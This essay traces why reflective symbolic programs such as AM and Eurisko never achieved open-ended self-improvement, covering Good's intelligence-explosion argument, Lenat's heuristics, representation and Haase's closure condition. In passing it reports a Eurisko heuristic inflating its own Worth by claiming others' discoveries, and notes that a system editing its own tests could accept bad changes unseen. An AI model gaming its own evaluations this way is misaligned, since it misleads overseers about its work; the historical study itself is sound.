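# Why reflective symbolic AI systems never achieved open-ended self-improvement

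## Programs that could change themselves, and what was expected of them

In symbolic artificial intelligence (AI), programmers write knowledge as explicit rules, frames (records with named fields) or formulas that people can read. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, several researchers built symbolic programs that could inspect and rewrite their own rules, their vocabulary and, in some cases, the code that chose their next step. Some improved for a while, but none kept improving without human help. Researchers disagree about why. The proposed causes are the way the programs represented knowledge, how little knowledge they had, the growing amount of computation needed to run learned rules, unreliable judgements about which changes were good, the computation needed to reason about reasoning, and the small computers of the time.

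### Rules, units and levels

A symbolic system is a program that keeps its knowledge in a readable form. MYCIN, a Stanford program for medical diagnosis, is a standard example. A physician could read its if-then rules one at a time and dispute any of them.

Many rules of this kind are heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest, judge or rule out a step without guaranteeing success. Douglas Lenat, the Stanford computer scientist who built the two programs at the centre of this history, AM and its successor Eurisko, collected hundreds of them. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980) gives the everyday example "if an object is falling, catch it", which is usually good advice but not for a soldering iron. A more typical example comes from AM, which explored elementary mathematics: if a function takes two arguments of the same kind, look at what happens when they are equal. Multiplication then yields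 squaring, and addition yields doubling. Merging the arguments is a change operator, a procedure that makes a new concept, rule or program by altering or combining existing ones.

Eurisko stored each concept as a record called a unit, whose named fields were called slots. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) includes the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a spaceship wargame. Its Worth slot holds a number from 0 to 1000 for how useful such guns are on a ship, and its MyWorth slot holds a number for how useful the unit itself has been to Eurisko. Worth fell from 500 to 100 over many simulated battles because a ship could buy enough armour to be safe from these guns. MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 because Eurisko had spent time searching for analogies between the gun and other weapons, with little result.

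Those two slots show the difference between the object level and the metalevel. Object-level reasoning concerns the task, such as whether energy guns are worth their price. Metalevel reasoning concerns that reasoning, such as whether working on the energy-gun record was a good use of time.

A reflective system represents some of its own rules, code or reasoning as data that it can inspect and change. Eurisko did this in several places. Each heuristic had its own unit, so a rule that lowered the Worth of a disappointing weapon could also lower the Worth of a disappointing rule. Each kind of slot also had a unit, as did the main control loop, which selected something to work on, did the work and then ran a post-mortem. AM represented far less of itself this way. In *AM*, his doctoral thesis on the program, Lenat (1976) wrote that perhaps its most serious limitation was that the conditions in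 its heuristics could take any form, which made it hard for AM to analyse them or build new ones. Lenat had assumed that only he would need to do so.

Open-ended self-improvement requires more than reflection. Each round of changes must make further useful changes possible, with no fixed stopping point and no outside repair. An optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code, doesn't meet this standard. If it compiles its own source code, it produces a faster version of itself. When that version compiles the same source code, it produces an identical copy of itself, so the improvement stops after one round.

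### What different programs could reflect on

Programs called "reflective" differed widely in what they had access to. Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS at Stanford in the 1970s to work with MYCIN. *Knowledge-based Systems in Artificial Intelligence*, by Davis and Lenat, groups the ways TEIRESIAS used knowledge about rules under explanation, knowledge acquisition and strategies. Other designs had access to the interpreter that ran the program, or to the record of a search.

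| System | What it could represent about itself | Use it made of that |
|---|---|---|
| TEIRESIAS | The rules of the expert system it served | Explaining conclusions, helping an expert add or correct rules, choosing which rules to try |
| Eurisko | Its heuristics, its kinds of slot, its control loop | Creating, revising and re-rating rules and slots |
| 3-Lisp, a programming language | The state of the interpreter running the program | Changing how the rest of the program would run |
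| Soar, a general problem-solving architecture | Points where its own problem solving got stuck | Working out a way past the obstacle and storing it as a new rule |
| PRODIGY, a planning program | The trace of its own search for a plan | Learning rules for making better choices in later searches |
| Gödel machine, a theoretical design | A formal description of its own code and hardware | Rewriting its code after proving that the rewrite would pay |

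The table does not rank these systems. TEIRESIAS represented rules in detail, but a human expert supplied the substance of each new one. 3-Lisp gave a programmer deep access to a running program but included no standard for what would make the program better.

### Good's argument and Lenat's assumption

The expectation that self-improvement would lead to further self-improvement is older than any of these programs. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His better-known version came six years later, and Yudkowsky (2013) quotes its central paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of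 the cleverest person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it, a condition included in the quotation in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper). According to organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

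The argument is valid as far as it goes, but it does not establish how much better each new machine would be, or what resources designing it would take. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes on this point, identified the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Without a premise of this kind, each improvement can be smaller than the last.

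Good's argument also starts from a machine already above human level, and the symbolic programs started far below it. They were also a different kind of machine from the one Good (1965) expected in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which would rely on vast artificial neural circuitry. The failure of a program like Eurisko to achieve runaway self-improvement therefore does not directly test his claim. It does bear on his unstated premise, because it shows what can happen to returns when a program works on its own methods.

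Lenat's hopes had a more practical origin. Engineers in the 1970s built expert systems by interviewing specialists and coding what they said. Lenat called this slow transfer of expertise, usually known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the central problem of the field. Specialists found it especially hard to put their heuristics into words, which limited how much a better interface could help. He proposed, more radically, to remove both the engineer and the expert and let the program discover knowledge for itself.

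He set out the case for this in five steps:

1. Heuristics can guide the development of a new domain of knowledge.
2. As a domain develops, it needs new heuristics.
3. Heuristics can guide the development of new heuristics.
4. As a domain develops, it needs new ways of representing knowledge.
5. Heuristics can guide the development of those too.

AM's results supported the first two steps. After it moved from sets to numbers, its share of useless definitions rose sharply because it was still using heuristics about sets. The argument for self-improvement depends on the third step, which assumes that heuristics are a subject like any other, with their own concepts, regularities and rules of thumb. If so, a program that can improve concepts can improve its heuristics with the same machinery.

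Lenat recalled in 1983 that, at the time of AM, it had seemed straightforward to add "Heuristics" as one more field for the program to explore. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which he wrote with Brown, repeats the recollection. Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976, so the assumption dates from that year. He was more cautious in his thesis of the same year, where he described the creation of rules that work on rules as an open problem, "both nontrivial and indispensable", and warned that finding even one such rule is hard. But he also wrote that his intuition told him the right ten such rules could correct AM's neglect of the metalevel.

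By 1980 Lenat had a positive argument for the assumption. He reasoned that domains of knowledge differ mostly by degree, in how complex or how formal they are, so the sensible first hypothesis is that heuristics about heuristics need no special treatment. He illustrated this with a rule under which the program should consider creating more specialized versions of any concept that is only occasionally useful. The rule applies to mathematical operations such as composing two functions, to heuristics, and to itself, since it too is only occasionally useful. Lenat listed four narrower versions of the rule that it might produce, including one that waits until a concept has proved useful at least three times.

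He expected a program built this way to regulate itself. With a fixed stock of heuristics, it would make useful discoveries at a slowly falling rate. At some point it would do better to stop exploring the domain, look for better heuristics, and then return to the domain with them. When new heuristics also became hard to find, it would look for a new representation. Because no step in this cycle requires a human to repair the program, this was a proposal for open-ended self-improvement and not only for a program that learns.

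### Access and improvement

Lenat put Eurisko's control loop into units so that the program could modify its own control code, but he reports that the attempts always resulted in bugs. Although Eurisko could change this code, it had no way to propose good changes or to recognize bad ones before they did harm.

Some simple bookkeeping, which is not a published result, helps to keep the two apart. Suppose a system proposes many changes to itself. Let *p* be the hit rate, the share of proposed changes that would be useful. Let *b* be the chance that the system accepts a useful change, and *a* the chance that it accepts a bad one. A useful change brings a gain *g*, a bad one a loss *l*, and *k* is the running cost that the changes add, averaged over all proposals. Then

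net gain per proposed change = *p·b·g* − (1 − *p*)*·a·l* − *k*.

Suppose one proposal in ten is useful (*p* = 0.1), the system accepts nine useful changes in ten (*b* = 0.9), gains and losses are the same size (*g* = *l* = 1), and there is no overhead (*k* = 0). If the system also accepts a fifth of the bad changes (*a* = 0.2), the net gain is 0.09 − 0.18 = −0.09, so it gets worse with every round even though it accepts nearly every good idea. If it accepts only one bad change in twenty (*a* = 0.05), the net gain is 0.09 − 0.045 = +0.045, so it improves with the same proposals and the same access to its own code.

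The break-even point in this example is *a* = 0.1, but it depends strongly on the hit rate. If only one proposal in a hundred is useful, the system must reject more than 99 per cent of the bad ones to break even. An overhead of 0.045 per proposal would cancel the gain in the favourable case. The builders knew of such dangers. Lenat's list of ways a heuristic can go wrong includes having a bad effect and having a good effect that takes too long to be worth it.

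The rate of improvement is the net gain divided by the effort of generating and testing one change. That effort matters more at the metalevel. Lenat estimated that testing a rule takes about ten times as much effort as testing an object-level concept, since trying out a rule may mean creating and testing a dozen concepts. At ten times the effort, the example's net gain of +0.045 becomes 0.0045 per unit of effort, before allowing for any lower hit rate among rules.

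A positive rate is still not enough for open-ended improvement, because the quantities change as the system does. The easy changes are made first, so *p* falls. A system that edits its own tests can also raise *a* without detecting it. Yudkowsky borrows the multiplication factor from nuclear fission to describe how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. With a factor of one half, an initial gain of 1 leads to a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2. Above a factor of one, growth sustains itself, even if the margin is small. The first human-made critical reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a factor of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes.

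He also gives a pessimistic case in which improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of the effort *w*, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. If *w* = 1000, the natural logarithm is about 6.91, and adding that to the effort raises the next result by less than 0.01. Lenat's cycle of new heuristics and new representations was in effect a plan for keeping the factor above one.

In these terms, the explanation from representation is that *p* was low, and the explanation from missing knowledge is that *p* was low and *g* was small. The explanation from learned rules attributes the failure to *k*, and the explanation from evaluation attributes it to *a* and sometimes also to *b*. The explanation from reasoning about reasoning is that generating and testing each change took too much computation, and the explanation from computing power is that too little computation was available to make enough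 attempts.

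## What AM and Eurisko did and where they stopped

### AM's route from sets to prime numbers

AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union, deletion and equality, and about 250 heuristics. It had no concept of number or of proof. Each concept had 25 fields, which Lenat called facets, for such things as definitions, examples, generalizations and worth. Most were blank at the start, and AM worked by repeatedly picking a facet of some concept and trying to fill it in.

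AM chose which facet to work on next from an agenda, a list of tasks such as finding examples of set equality, each stored with the reasons for doing it. It took the task with the best reasons, ran the heuristics that applied, and went back to the agenda. Heuristics could fill in the facet, add tasks to the agenda or define a new concept. AM dropped uninteresting new concepts, kept mildly interesting ones as entries in existing records, and gave very interesting ones their own records, each with many more facets to fill in.

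AM's route to numbers began when it looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One of its heuristics was that if a test fails ten times as often as it succeeds, a weaker version may be more interesting. AM therefore weakened "is equal to" to "has the same length as".

Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko at MIT, describes the next step in *Discovery Systems* (1987). A heuristic called CANONIZE took the strict test for equality and the weak one, which compared only length, and looked for a standard form that would turn any two lists of the same length into equal lists. Replacing every element with the symbol T does this, so (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both become (T, T, T), which can then stand for the number three. It was Lenat, not AM, who called these collections numbers when he saw them. AM then restricted its existing operations to collections of T's, which gave it addition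 and multiplication.

AM then followed a heuristic of studying the inverse of an interesting function, and the inverse of multiplication gives the divisors of a number. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, and the numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes. In Haase's account, AM instead reached the primes by finding that some factorizations were pairs and looking for the numbers that had them. By restricting addition to primes, AM arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. It also conjectured that every number has a unique set of prime factors.

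AM rediscovered hundreds of concepts in about an hour, according to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*. None of the mathematics AM found on its own was new to mathematicians, though some of it was new to Lenat.

Then the discoveries became scarce. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the journalist George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, puts the change after the first 200 or so discoveries. AM began defining things such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10. When the priority of the best task dropped too low, AM ran a special set of rules to suggest new tasks, but these rules eventually ran out of suggestions too. Finally, AM printed a warning that no task on the agenda had a priority above 200.

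Haase found a mechanical reason for part of this. CANONIZE could recognize only a few simple changes to a list, such as reordering or deleting its elements. A collection of identical T's has no further structure of that kind, so the step that had taken AM from sets to numbers could not have worked again.

### How Eurisko worked on its own heuristics

Eurisko kept AM's agenda but gave each broad topic, such as games or number theory, an agenda of its own. Its control loop chose a topic to work on for minutes or, rarely, days, then chose tasks within that topic and heuristics to run for each task. The Worth number in each unit affected these choices. Other things being equal, Eurisko favored heuristics with higher Worth. If a task failed, Eurisko usually put it back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

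Eurisko never managed to rewrite this loop without introducing bugs, but Lenat reported smaller benefits from storing it as units. The program could explain what it was doing and detect many infinite loops from its records of normal running times. It could also repair some badly built heuristics. Each heuristic had a first test meant to check quickly for possible relevance and a second, slower test for real relevance, and Eurisko could correct a new heuristic if its first test took longer than its second.

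The clearest case of Eurisko improving its own methods involves a heuristic called H12. H12 had succeeded many times, so another heuristic led Eurisko to generalize it. H12's quick test joined several conditions with AND, and Eurisko made a copy that joined them with OR. The copy passed the quick test much more often but the full test no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in the conditions of any heuristic. Most of the new heuristics were too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how they performed. The rule about AND and a variant of one other became permanent.

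This is a complete cycle of self-modification, with a change, a test and a lesson that affects later changes. However, the lesson only keeps Eurisko from repeating one kind of bad edit and does not help it find good ones.

### Results in mathematics and circuit design

For mathematics, Lenat worked with W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon to condense most of AM's heuristics into 50. Eurisko started with about 200 mathematical concepts. In about 500 hours of running, it considered another 1,000 and judged 200 of them interesting. People who later inspected those 200 agreed. The 200 new concepts included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful types of slot.

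One of the heuristics came from factoring. Multiplying two numbers is quick, but finding every factorization of a number is slow, and Eurisko had spent more time factoring than it would have spent looking for a better method. The resulting heuristic was that it is usually worth searching for a fast way to compute an inverse function, even if the program will use it only once. That is sensible advice in many fields, but Eurisko found no powerful heuristic specific to sets or numbers, which is what Lenat had wanted it to find when AM's heuristics stopped working. He suggested, without testing either explanation, that elementary mathematics might be too well explored to leave much for simple induction, or that he had organized Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

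Eurisko did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, a field with few experts. It found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once, after a human changed how the problem was posed. The program had started with charge carriers moving through semiconductors, but James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, decided that this level was too low and moved the work to conduction paths. Eurisko also extended its own vocabulary. When the list of parts for each device grew long, it replaced the single slot for parts with separate slots for gates, wires and other components. Lenat thought such changes were among the most important things Eurisko could do, but they were rare. When Eurisko edited its own Lisp code, it made a few improvements and many useless or harmful changes.

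### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko became famous for competing in a wargame tournament, Traveller's Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. A ship had about 50 design parameters, often with ten or more possible values each, so nobody could try every combination. The battles needed little tactical skill, and the better fleet usually won.

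Lenat entered 146 units by hand to describe the game, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered this fleet and simulated battles between the versions, about 10,000 by Johnson's account. After each battle, it listed the differences between winner and loser and proposed several rules that could explain the result. It checked these against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built fleets that followed one and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The first alterations were random, but Eurisko gradually came to use the surviving rules to choose what to alter.

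Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty fast ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left 81 of Eurisko's ships against 15, and the fourth left 46 against 1. Eurisko had also found that a tiny, very agile ship was almost impossible to hit, after one such lifeboat survived the destruction of the rest of its fleet. The final opponent in 1981 surrendered when Lenat explained that this ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs, as many times as necessary.

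Many of the discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and, according to Lenat, published the final version only about a week before the event. He told Johnson that in the first year a week would not have been enough to find a winning fleet. But some of what Eurisko had learned still applied, including a rule that the best value for a design feature is usually near, but not at, an extreme. Eurisko won again with very different ships, which were fast and had no armour. Lenat said the organizers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

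The 1982 win is the best evidence that one round of Eurisko's learning reduced the work needed for the next. The evidence from the first win, in 1981, is more mixed. A less extreme version of the same fleet design took second place that year, so Eurisko was not the only way to arrive at that design. Lenat also did not compare Eurisko with a simpler program that altered fleets at random and kept the winners. Without that comparison, the victory shows that simulating thousands of battles was a good way to prepare for this game, but not how much the self-written heuristics added.

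Lenat regularly intervened in Eurisko's runs. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually each morning, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. The work took 1,300 hours of processor time, which implies roughly a hundred inspections. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko produced all the unusual designs, while he caught errors that the program would have taken a very long time to correct.

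Lenat did part of the program's evaluation himself in his morning inspections, which lowered the rate at which bad changes survived. Eurisko's own ratings had serious faults. For example, one heuristic gained a nearly perfect Worth by crediting itself with other heuristics' discoveries. The published results therefore describe what Lenat and Eurisko did together, and nobody knows how far Eurisko would have improved itself without his inspections.

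### The dispute over what AM had shown

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) made the first detailed challenge to AM in *AM: a case study in AI methodology*. They compared different parts of the AM thesis and found that its descriptions of the program were inconsistent. They argued that AI researchers too often built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others nothing stable to build on. AM was their example because its performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure.

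Lenat saw the criticism before it appeared in print and drafted a reply in October 1982. He agreed with its general moral but wished that its authors had chosen someone else's program. He also conceded many of the details. The rules for suggesting new tasks had moved from one part of the program to another from month to month. The thesis listed more than 240 heuristics, but he had merged many of them in the code, leaving about 150 pieces, some very large. He insisted that the control structure was as simple as he had described and that any complexity was in the rules.

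In one passage of the draft, Lenat wrote that a fundamental source of AM's power was the way it wrote and tested tiny Lisp programs. The thesis had presented AM mainly as a demonstration of what a large body of heuristics could do. If much of the power came from the underlying code, readers of the thesis had given the heuristics too much credit.

In their published reply, Lenat and Brown accepted that Lenat should have made the code available. They attributed most of the gaps to the ordinary process of turning long pieces of code into short English phrases. They also admitted some real inconsistencies, which they said arose because the program kept changing while Lenat was writing about it.

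Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, took a harsher view in *Lenat's AM program* (1987). He judged AM a success as a display of interesting behaviour but a failure of method, because nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to find out why it worked. More than ten years after AM, he wrote, researchers still did not know.

Another possibility is that the failure of AM and Eurisko supports no general law about self-improving systems. Nobody had established what kept either program going, so nobody could say why it stopped. Between AM and Eurisko, Lenat changed the heuristics, the slots, the computer and most of the subjects, and he also edited Eurisko's results by hand. A bug, a badly chosen threshold or a change in his own habits could have stalled either program, and the published record would look much the same. There were only two programs, both by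 Lenat, and other researchers could not run Eurisko to check.

Researchers have experimented with AM and rebuilt at least parts of both AM and Eurisko. In experiments described in his thesis, Lenat altered AM's Worth numbers and heuristics, removed concepts, and added plane geometry. AM withstood many of these changes better than he had expected. Haase rebuilt parts of both programs, and a group led by Bruce Porter at the University of Texas at Austin wrote a Prolog version of AM called *am-utexas*. But nobody has run a set of experiments that removes one suspected source of AM's success at a time and measures the effect.

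Dietterich proposed that AM succeeded because its operations for making concepts, applied to its starting concepts, led to a region full of interesting mathematics. In that case the heuristics mattered little, and an exhaustive search would have taken longer but still been feasible. Work by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, gave this idea some support. His operators rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more by brute force. Shen's result does not prove that AM worked in the same way. But if it did, AM declined simply because it had exhausted that region and moved into one with less interesting mathematics to find.

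The methodological objection is therefore a reason not to cite AM or Eurisko as proof of a single cause. It doesn't undermine the observation that AM stopped making discoveries and could not start again. It also doesn't affect Haase's finding about CANONIZE, because that finding depends on how one mechanism worked and not on guesses about the whole program.

### The recovered source code

For decades the missing experiments looked impossible to run. Lenat said in later years that he had kept no copy of either program. He died in 2023, and that November the code turned up in a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the Lisp programmer White_Flame recounts finding it through Lenat's thesis, which names the files a reader would need to "steal AM". A search for those names led to Lenat's directory, which held files for AM, Eurisko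 and Traveller. The files had been behind a password until Lenat's death.

AM's code had not vanished entirely before that. Stanford's library holds a printout from December 1975, catalogued as Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp*. Eurisko was the greater loss because Lenat had guarded it more closely. Another programmer, seveno4, has since got Eurisko running, almost unchanged, on a modern revival of Interlisp, the Lisp dialect Lenat used. The page seveno4 published with the code gives instructions for starting the program but no findings from running it.

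The recovery has shown that Eurisko existed as a working program and that others can now run it, but it has not yet settled any of the disputes. No one appears to have published a long unattended run, a repeat of the Traveller work or a test with parts of the program removed. A long unattended run would be especially useful because it would show what Eurisko does when nobody deletes its bad heuristics. There would still be some doubt about comparing the results with Lenat's, because he changed his programs constantly and the archived files may not match the versions behind his published results.

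### Lenat's three explanations

Lenat's explanation of what went wrong changed twice. At first he blamed AM's lack of heuristics suited to numbers. He added some by hand, but Johnson reports that the share of good concepts rose only slightly. This gave his explanation little support, though a few extra heuristics were not a full test of it. Eurisko was a more ambitious attempt to supply the missing heuristics, because it could write its own.

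By 1983 Lenat was giving more weight to representation. Small changes to AM's short Lisp definitions had often produced meaningful mathematics, while the same kinds of change to heuristics produced mostly rubbish until he redesigned how Eurisko stored them. He had drawn his criteria for a good discovery program from AM and Eurisko and was now using them to explain the same two programs. He called this argument "admittedly circular", and only new work in new subjects could test it.

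Lenat gave the third explanation in a 1987 paper with Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems who had served on his thesis committee. In a passage that Dietterich quotes, they wrote that the limit had been "the need to have a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine", meaning the ordinary knowledge that people share and seldom write down. They had expected the limit to be processor time, and had hoped it would be the need to learn new representations. Lenat was already acting on this idea. In 1984, as Yuxi Liu notes in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), he had launched Cyc, a project to enter millions of such facts and rules by hand.

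## The explanation from representation

Lenat and Brown traced both AM's early discoveries and the difficulty of building Eurisko to the way the programs represented their concepts. If they are right, AM's high initial hit rate had little to do with its heuristics, and the rate fell when the Lisp definitions of its concepts grew longer.

### Short programs and useful mathematics

Each of AM's concepts had a test, written in Lisp, that returned true for examples of the concept and false for everything else. AM typically made a new concept by changing part of an existing test and then checking what passed the new one. Lenat later wrote that AM had been exploring the space of small Lisp tests, not the space of mathematical concepts.

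His example is SetOfSets, the concept of a set whose elements are all sets. In simplified form, its test reads:

`s is a Set AND every element of s is a Set`

If a heuristic called for a more general version, AM could replace Set with List in both places:

`s is a List AND every element of s is a List`

AM did not check whether the result of this step meant anything. It treated the new test as defining a concept similar to SetOfSets but broader, opened a record for it, and might later look for examples. The substitution happens to work here because a list of lists is sensible to study. AM's other operators, such as those that combined two functions into one or removed one of a function's arguments, were equally mechanical.

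Such edits made sense so often because Lisp has mathematical roots. Its designer, John McCarthy, drew on Alonzo Church's theory of functions, and common mathematical functions are very short in Lisp. Lenat thought this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke". AM had also started with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same element more than once. Lenat considered bags the natural way to represent the numbers that go into a sum or a product, so he thought it meant little that AM later arrived at arithmetic.

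Brevity matters to a program that makes changes without regard to meaning because the number of possible expressions grows exponentially with length. If there are ten choices at each position, there are 1,000 expressions of length 3 and a trillion of length 12. At one test per second, a program would take 17 minutes to test all the shorter ones and about 32,000 years to test all the longer ones. The longer expressions may well include more useful concepts, but they would need to include a billion times as many for the program to find them at the same rate.

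AM had better odds than this because it began with useful expressions and changed them a little at a time. But as it built new concepts out of earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its operators produced fewer good results. Lenat saw four possible remedies: new operators, which he thought would seldom turn up; new heuristics to guide the old operators, which was the original plan for Eurisko; a new set of slots or programming primitives that made the definitions short again; or close work with a human expert. He came to regard the last two as the most promising, but he did not consider changing the slots until 1979, three years after he started work on Eurisko.

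### Why the same operators ruined heuristics

In those three years Lenat tried to get heuristics to improve one another the way they had improved mathematical concepts. The results, he wrote, were terrible "time after time". Each heuristic had a unit, but nearly all of its substance was in two slots, IF and THEN. Each slot held a large block of Lisp, many of them more than a page long, but the operators worked well on pieces of about two lines.

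A random change is more likely to break a long block of code than a short one, because the parts of a block depend on one another. Suppose that a random change to one line has a 95 per cent chance of being compatible with any other given line, and that these chances are independent. The change would be compatible with both other lines of a three-line block about 90 per cent of the time, but with all 59 other lines of a 60-line block only about 5 per cent of the time. This argument applies to operators that ignore meaning, so it applies less to the language models that some later systems use to propose changes.

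Lenat changed the representation rather than look for operators better suited to long blocks, because the operators, such as composing two functions or weakening a condition, were much the same in every field. He read through the IF and THEN blocks, looking for recurring code. Many heuristics, for example, ended by printing a message, so he moved the printing commands into a new slot called ThenFinallyPrint. He left out the details that they all shared, since the slot's definition now supplied them. He did the same for other categories of test and action until no general IF or THEN slot remained.

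The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. The old operators again began to produce what Lenat called a high percentage of winners. Eurisko also needed new kinds of slot, on average one for every seven heuristics it found. In mathematics, a newly made function was often disappointing because it gave the same answer every time, returned its input unchanged, or did the same thing as the function it came from. Three of the new slots covered these cases, so a heuristic could check for each one separately.

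This before-and-after comparison is the best evidence for the explanation from representation. The same kinds of operators began to work when applied to heuristics as the pieces of code became smaller. However, Lenat gave no hit rate for either arrangement, and the change took place over six years in which he altered much else in the program. Lenat also did much of the redesign himself. Eurisko could propose new slots by the same method, but it rarely did. If the hit rate depended on a vocabulary that mainly Lenat supplied, the program still needed outside repair, though of a different kind.

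### Eurisko's changes to its own code

Lenat had hoped to give Eurisko a unit for every function in its own code and every Lisp function that this code called. He got as far as 200 common Lisp functions and about half of Eurisko's own. The Lisp functions included EQ and EQUAL, which both test whether two things are the same. EQ is true only if its two arguments are the same object in memory. EQUAL is also true of two separate objects with the same contents, such as two lists that each contain *a* and *b*.

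Lenat recorded no connection between the Lisp functions EQ and EQUAL. Eurisko collected examples and non-examples of each and correctly conjectured that EQ is a special case of EQUAL. A heuristic then suggested adding an EQ test to the front of EQUAL, in case this made EQUAL faster. To Lenat's surprise, it did, because a small bug in his version of Lisp made EQUAL slow when its two arguments were the same object. Eurisko had discovered by experiment a flaw in software that other people used, and its finding led to an immediate repair.

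Eurisko then searched its own code for places to swap one test for the other, with worse results. Replacing EQ with EQUAL was mostly useless, and replacing EQUAL with EQ mostly introduced bugs, because code meant to match copies of a list fails if the test accepts only the original. A few replacements were improvements. Eurisko also wrote itself a rule to use EQ instead of EQUAL, where possible, to save time. Lenat recognized the rule as sound advice for Lisp programmers, but a programmer has to understand the surrounding code to judge where the change is possible.

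Eurisko then defined the things for which EQ and EQUAL always agree. These are Lisp's atoms, the basic symbols from which programs are built. After discovering atoms, it began overwriting data attached to them. This damaged the environment it was running in, and Lenat found it hard to prevent. Eurisko also made mistakes by deleting conditions joined by AND. When the conditions are independent, deleting one only makes the test more permissive. But programmers also use AND to run checks in order, for example to check that a list has a first element before examining that element. Without the first check, the second causes an error. Eurisko learned from these errors to distinguish the two uses of AND.

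Lenat concluded that a large program is a carefully engineered object in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", which a random change is far more likely to break than to improve. Eurisko succeeded at changing programs only when their code was already stored in units. For instance, a slot called ThenDefineNewConcepts always held a short series of calls that created new units, usually modified copies of old ones. Such regularities gave the operators information about what a piece of code was for and what form it should have.

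But Eurisko's control loop was also stored as units, and the program's attempts to rewrite it failed, so units were not enough. Lenat attributed the failure to missing knowledge, citing the program's "inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on". Small, labelled pieces of code made a blind edit less likely to do harm, but choosing a good edit to the control loop apparently required an understanding of programs that Eurisko did not have.

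### Haase's closure condition

Haase considered Lenat and Brown's analysis correct but incomplete, because a good starting language could not explain how a program kept extending that language. In a 1986 memo, he pointed out that some of AM's celebrated discoveries lay very close to its starting point. Multiplication was one syntactic step away and the function that lists a number's divisors was five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He thought AM's more important achievement was to define numbers and primes, because those concepts gave it something new to work with.

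Haase stated the requirement more precisely in 1987. A discovery program must be able to use the concepts it forms as inputs to the process that formed them. Otherwise, it makes whatever it can from its original vocabulary and stops.

Some arithmetic shows why this condition is necessary and what problem it creates. AM started with 115 concepts. An operator that combines any two of them, in either order and including a concept with itself, can make 115 × 115, or 13,225, new ones. A computer can check that many, but if the new concepts cannot themselves be combined, the search ends there. If they can, the second round offers about 175 million combinations and the third about 30,000 trillion. The program can then continue indefinitely, but only if it can choose which few combinations to try.

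Many of AM's heuristics met the condition, although Haase wrote in 1986 that failing to meet it had crippled many of the most powerful ones. One heuristic that met it looked for cases in which some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, and made the overlap a new concept. Because the result was an ordinary concept, the same heuristic could then look for overlaps between it and others.

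CANONIZE, the heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers, did not meet it. AM used it only once, because it could do nothing further with the rows of identical T's it produced. Haase also objected that a row of three T's is a single object that can stand for the number three, while the idea of the number is that all collections of three things have something in common. AM never recorded that these collections formed a class, and Lenat supplied that connection himself.

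Haase's own program, Cyrano, used a procedure called PARTITION in place of CANONIZE. Given the relation "has the same length as", PARTITION groups lists by length, so the number five is the class of all five-element lists. Operations on the lists carry over to the classes, so joining two lists end to end becomes addition. Because these classes are ordinary concepts in Cyrano's vocabulary, PARTITION can in principle sort them again, for example by grouping numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by seven.

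The first Cyrano, a prototype that copied most of Eurisko's design, reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. Starting from a set of operations on sets, it arrived at numbers and various operations on them. Haase then redesigned it around the closure condition. In 1987 he still expected Cyrano to take the second kind of step, such as grouping numbers by remainder, but had not seen it do so. The program also had not advanced far enough to show how it should choose among the many new vocabularies it could create. Haase had built in one filter, which rejected relations whose classes overlapped so much that they distinguished very little, and he described his other ideas for choosing as speculation.

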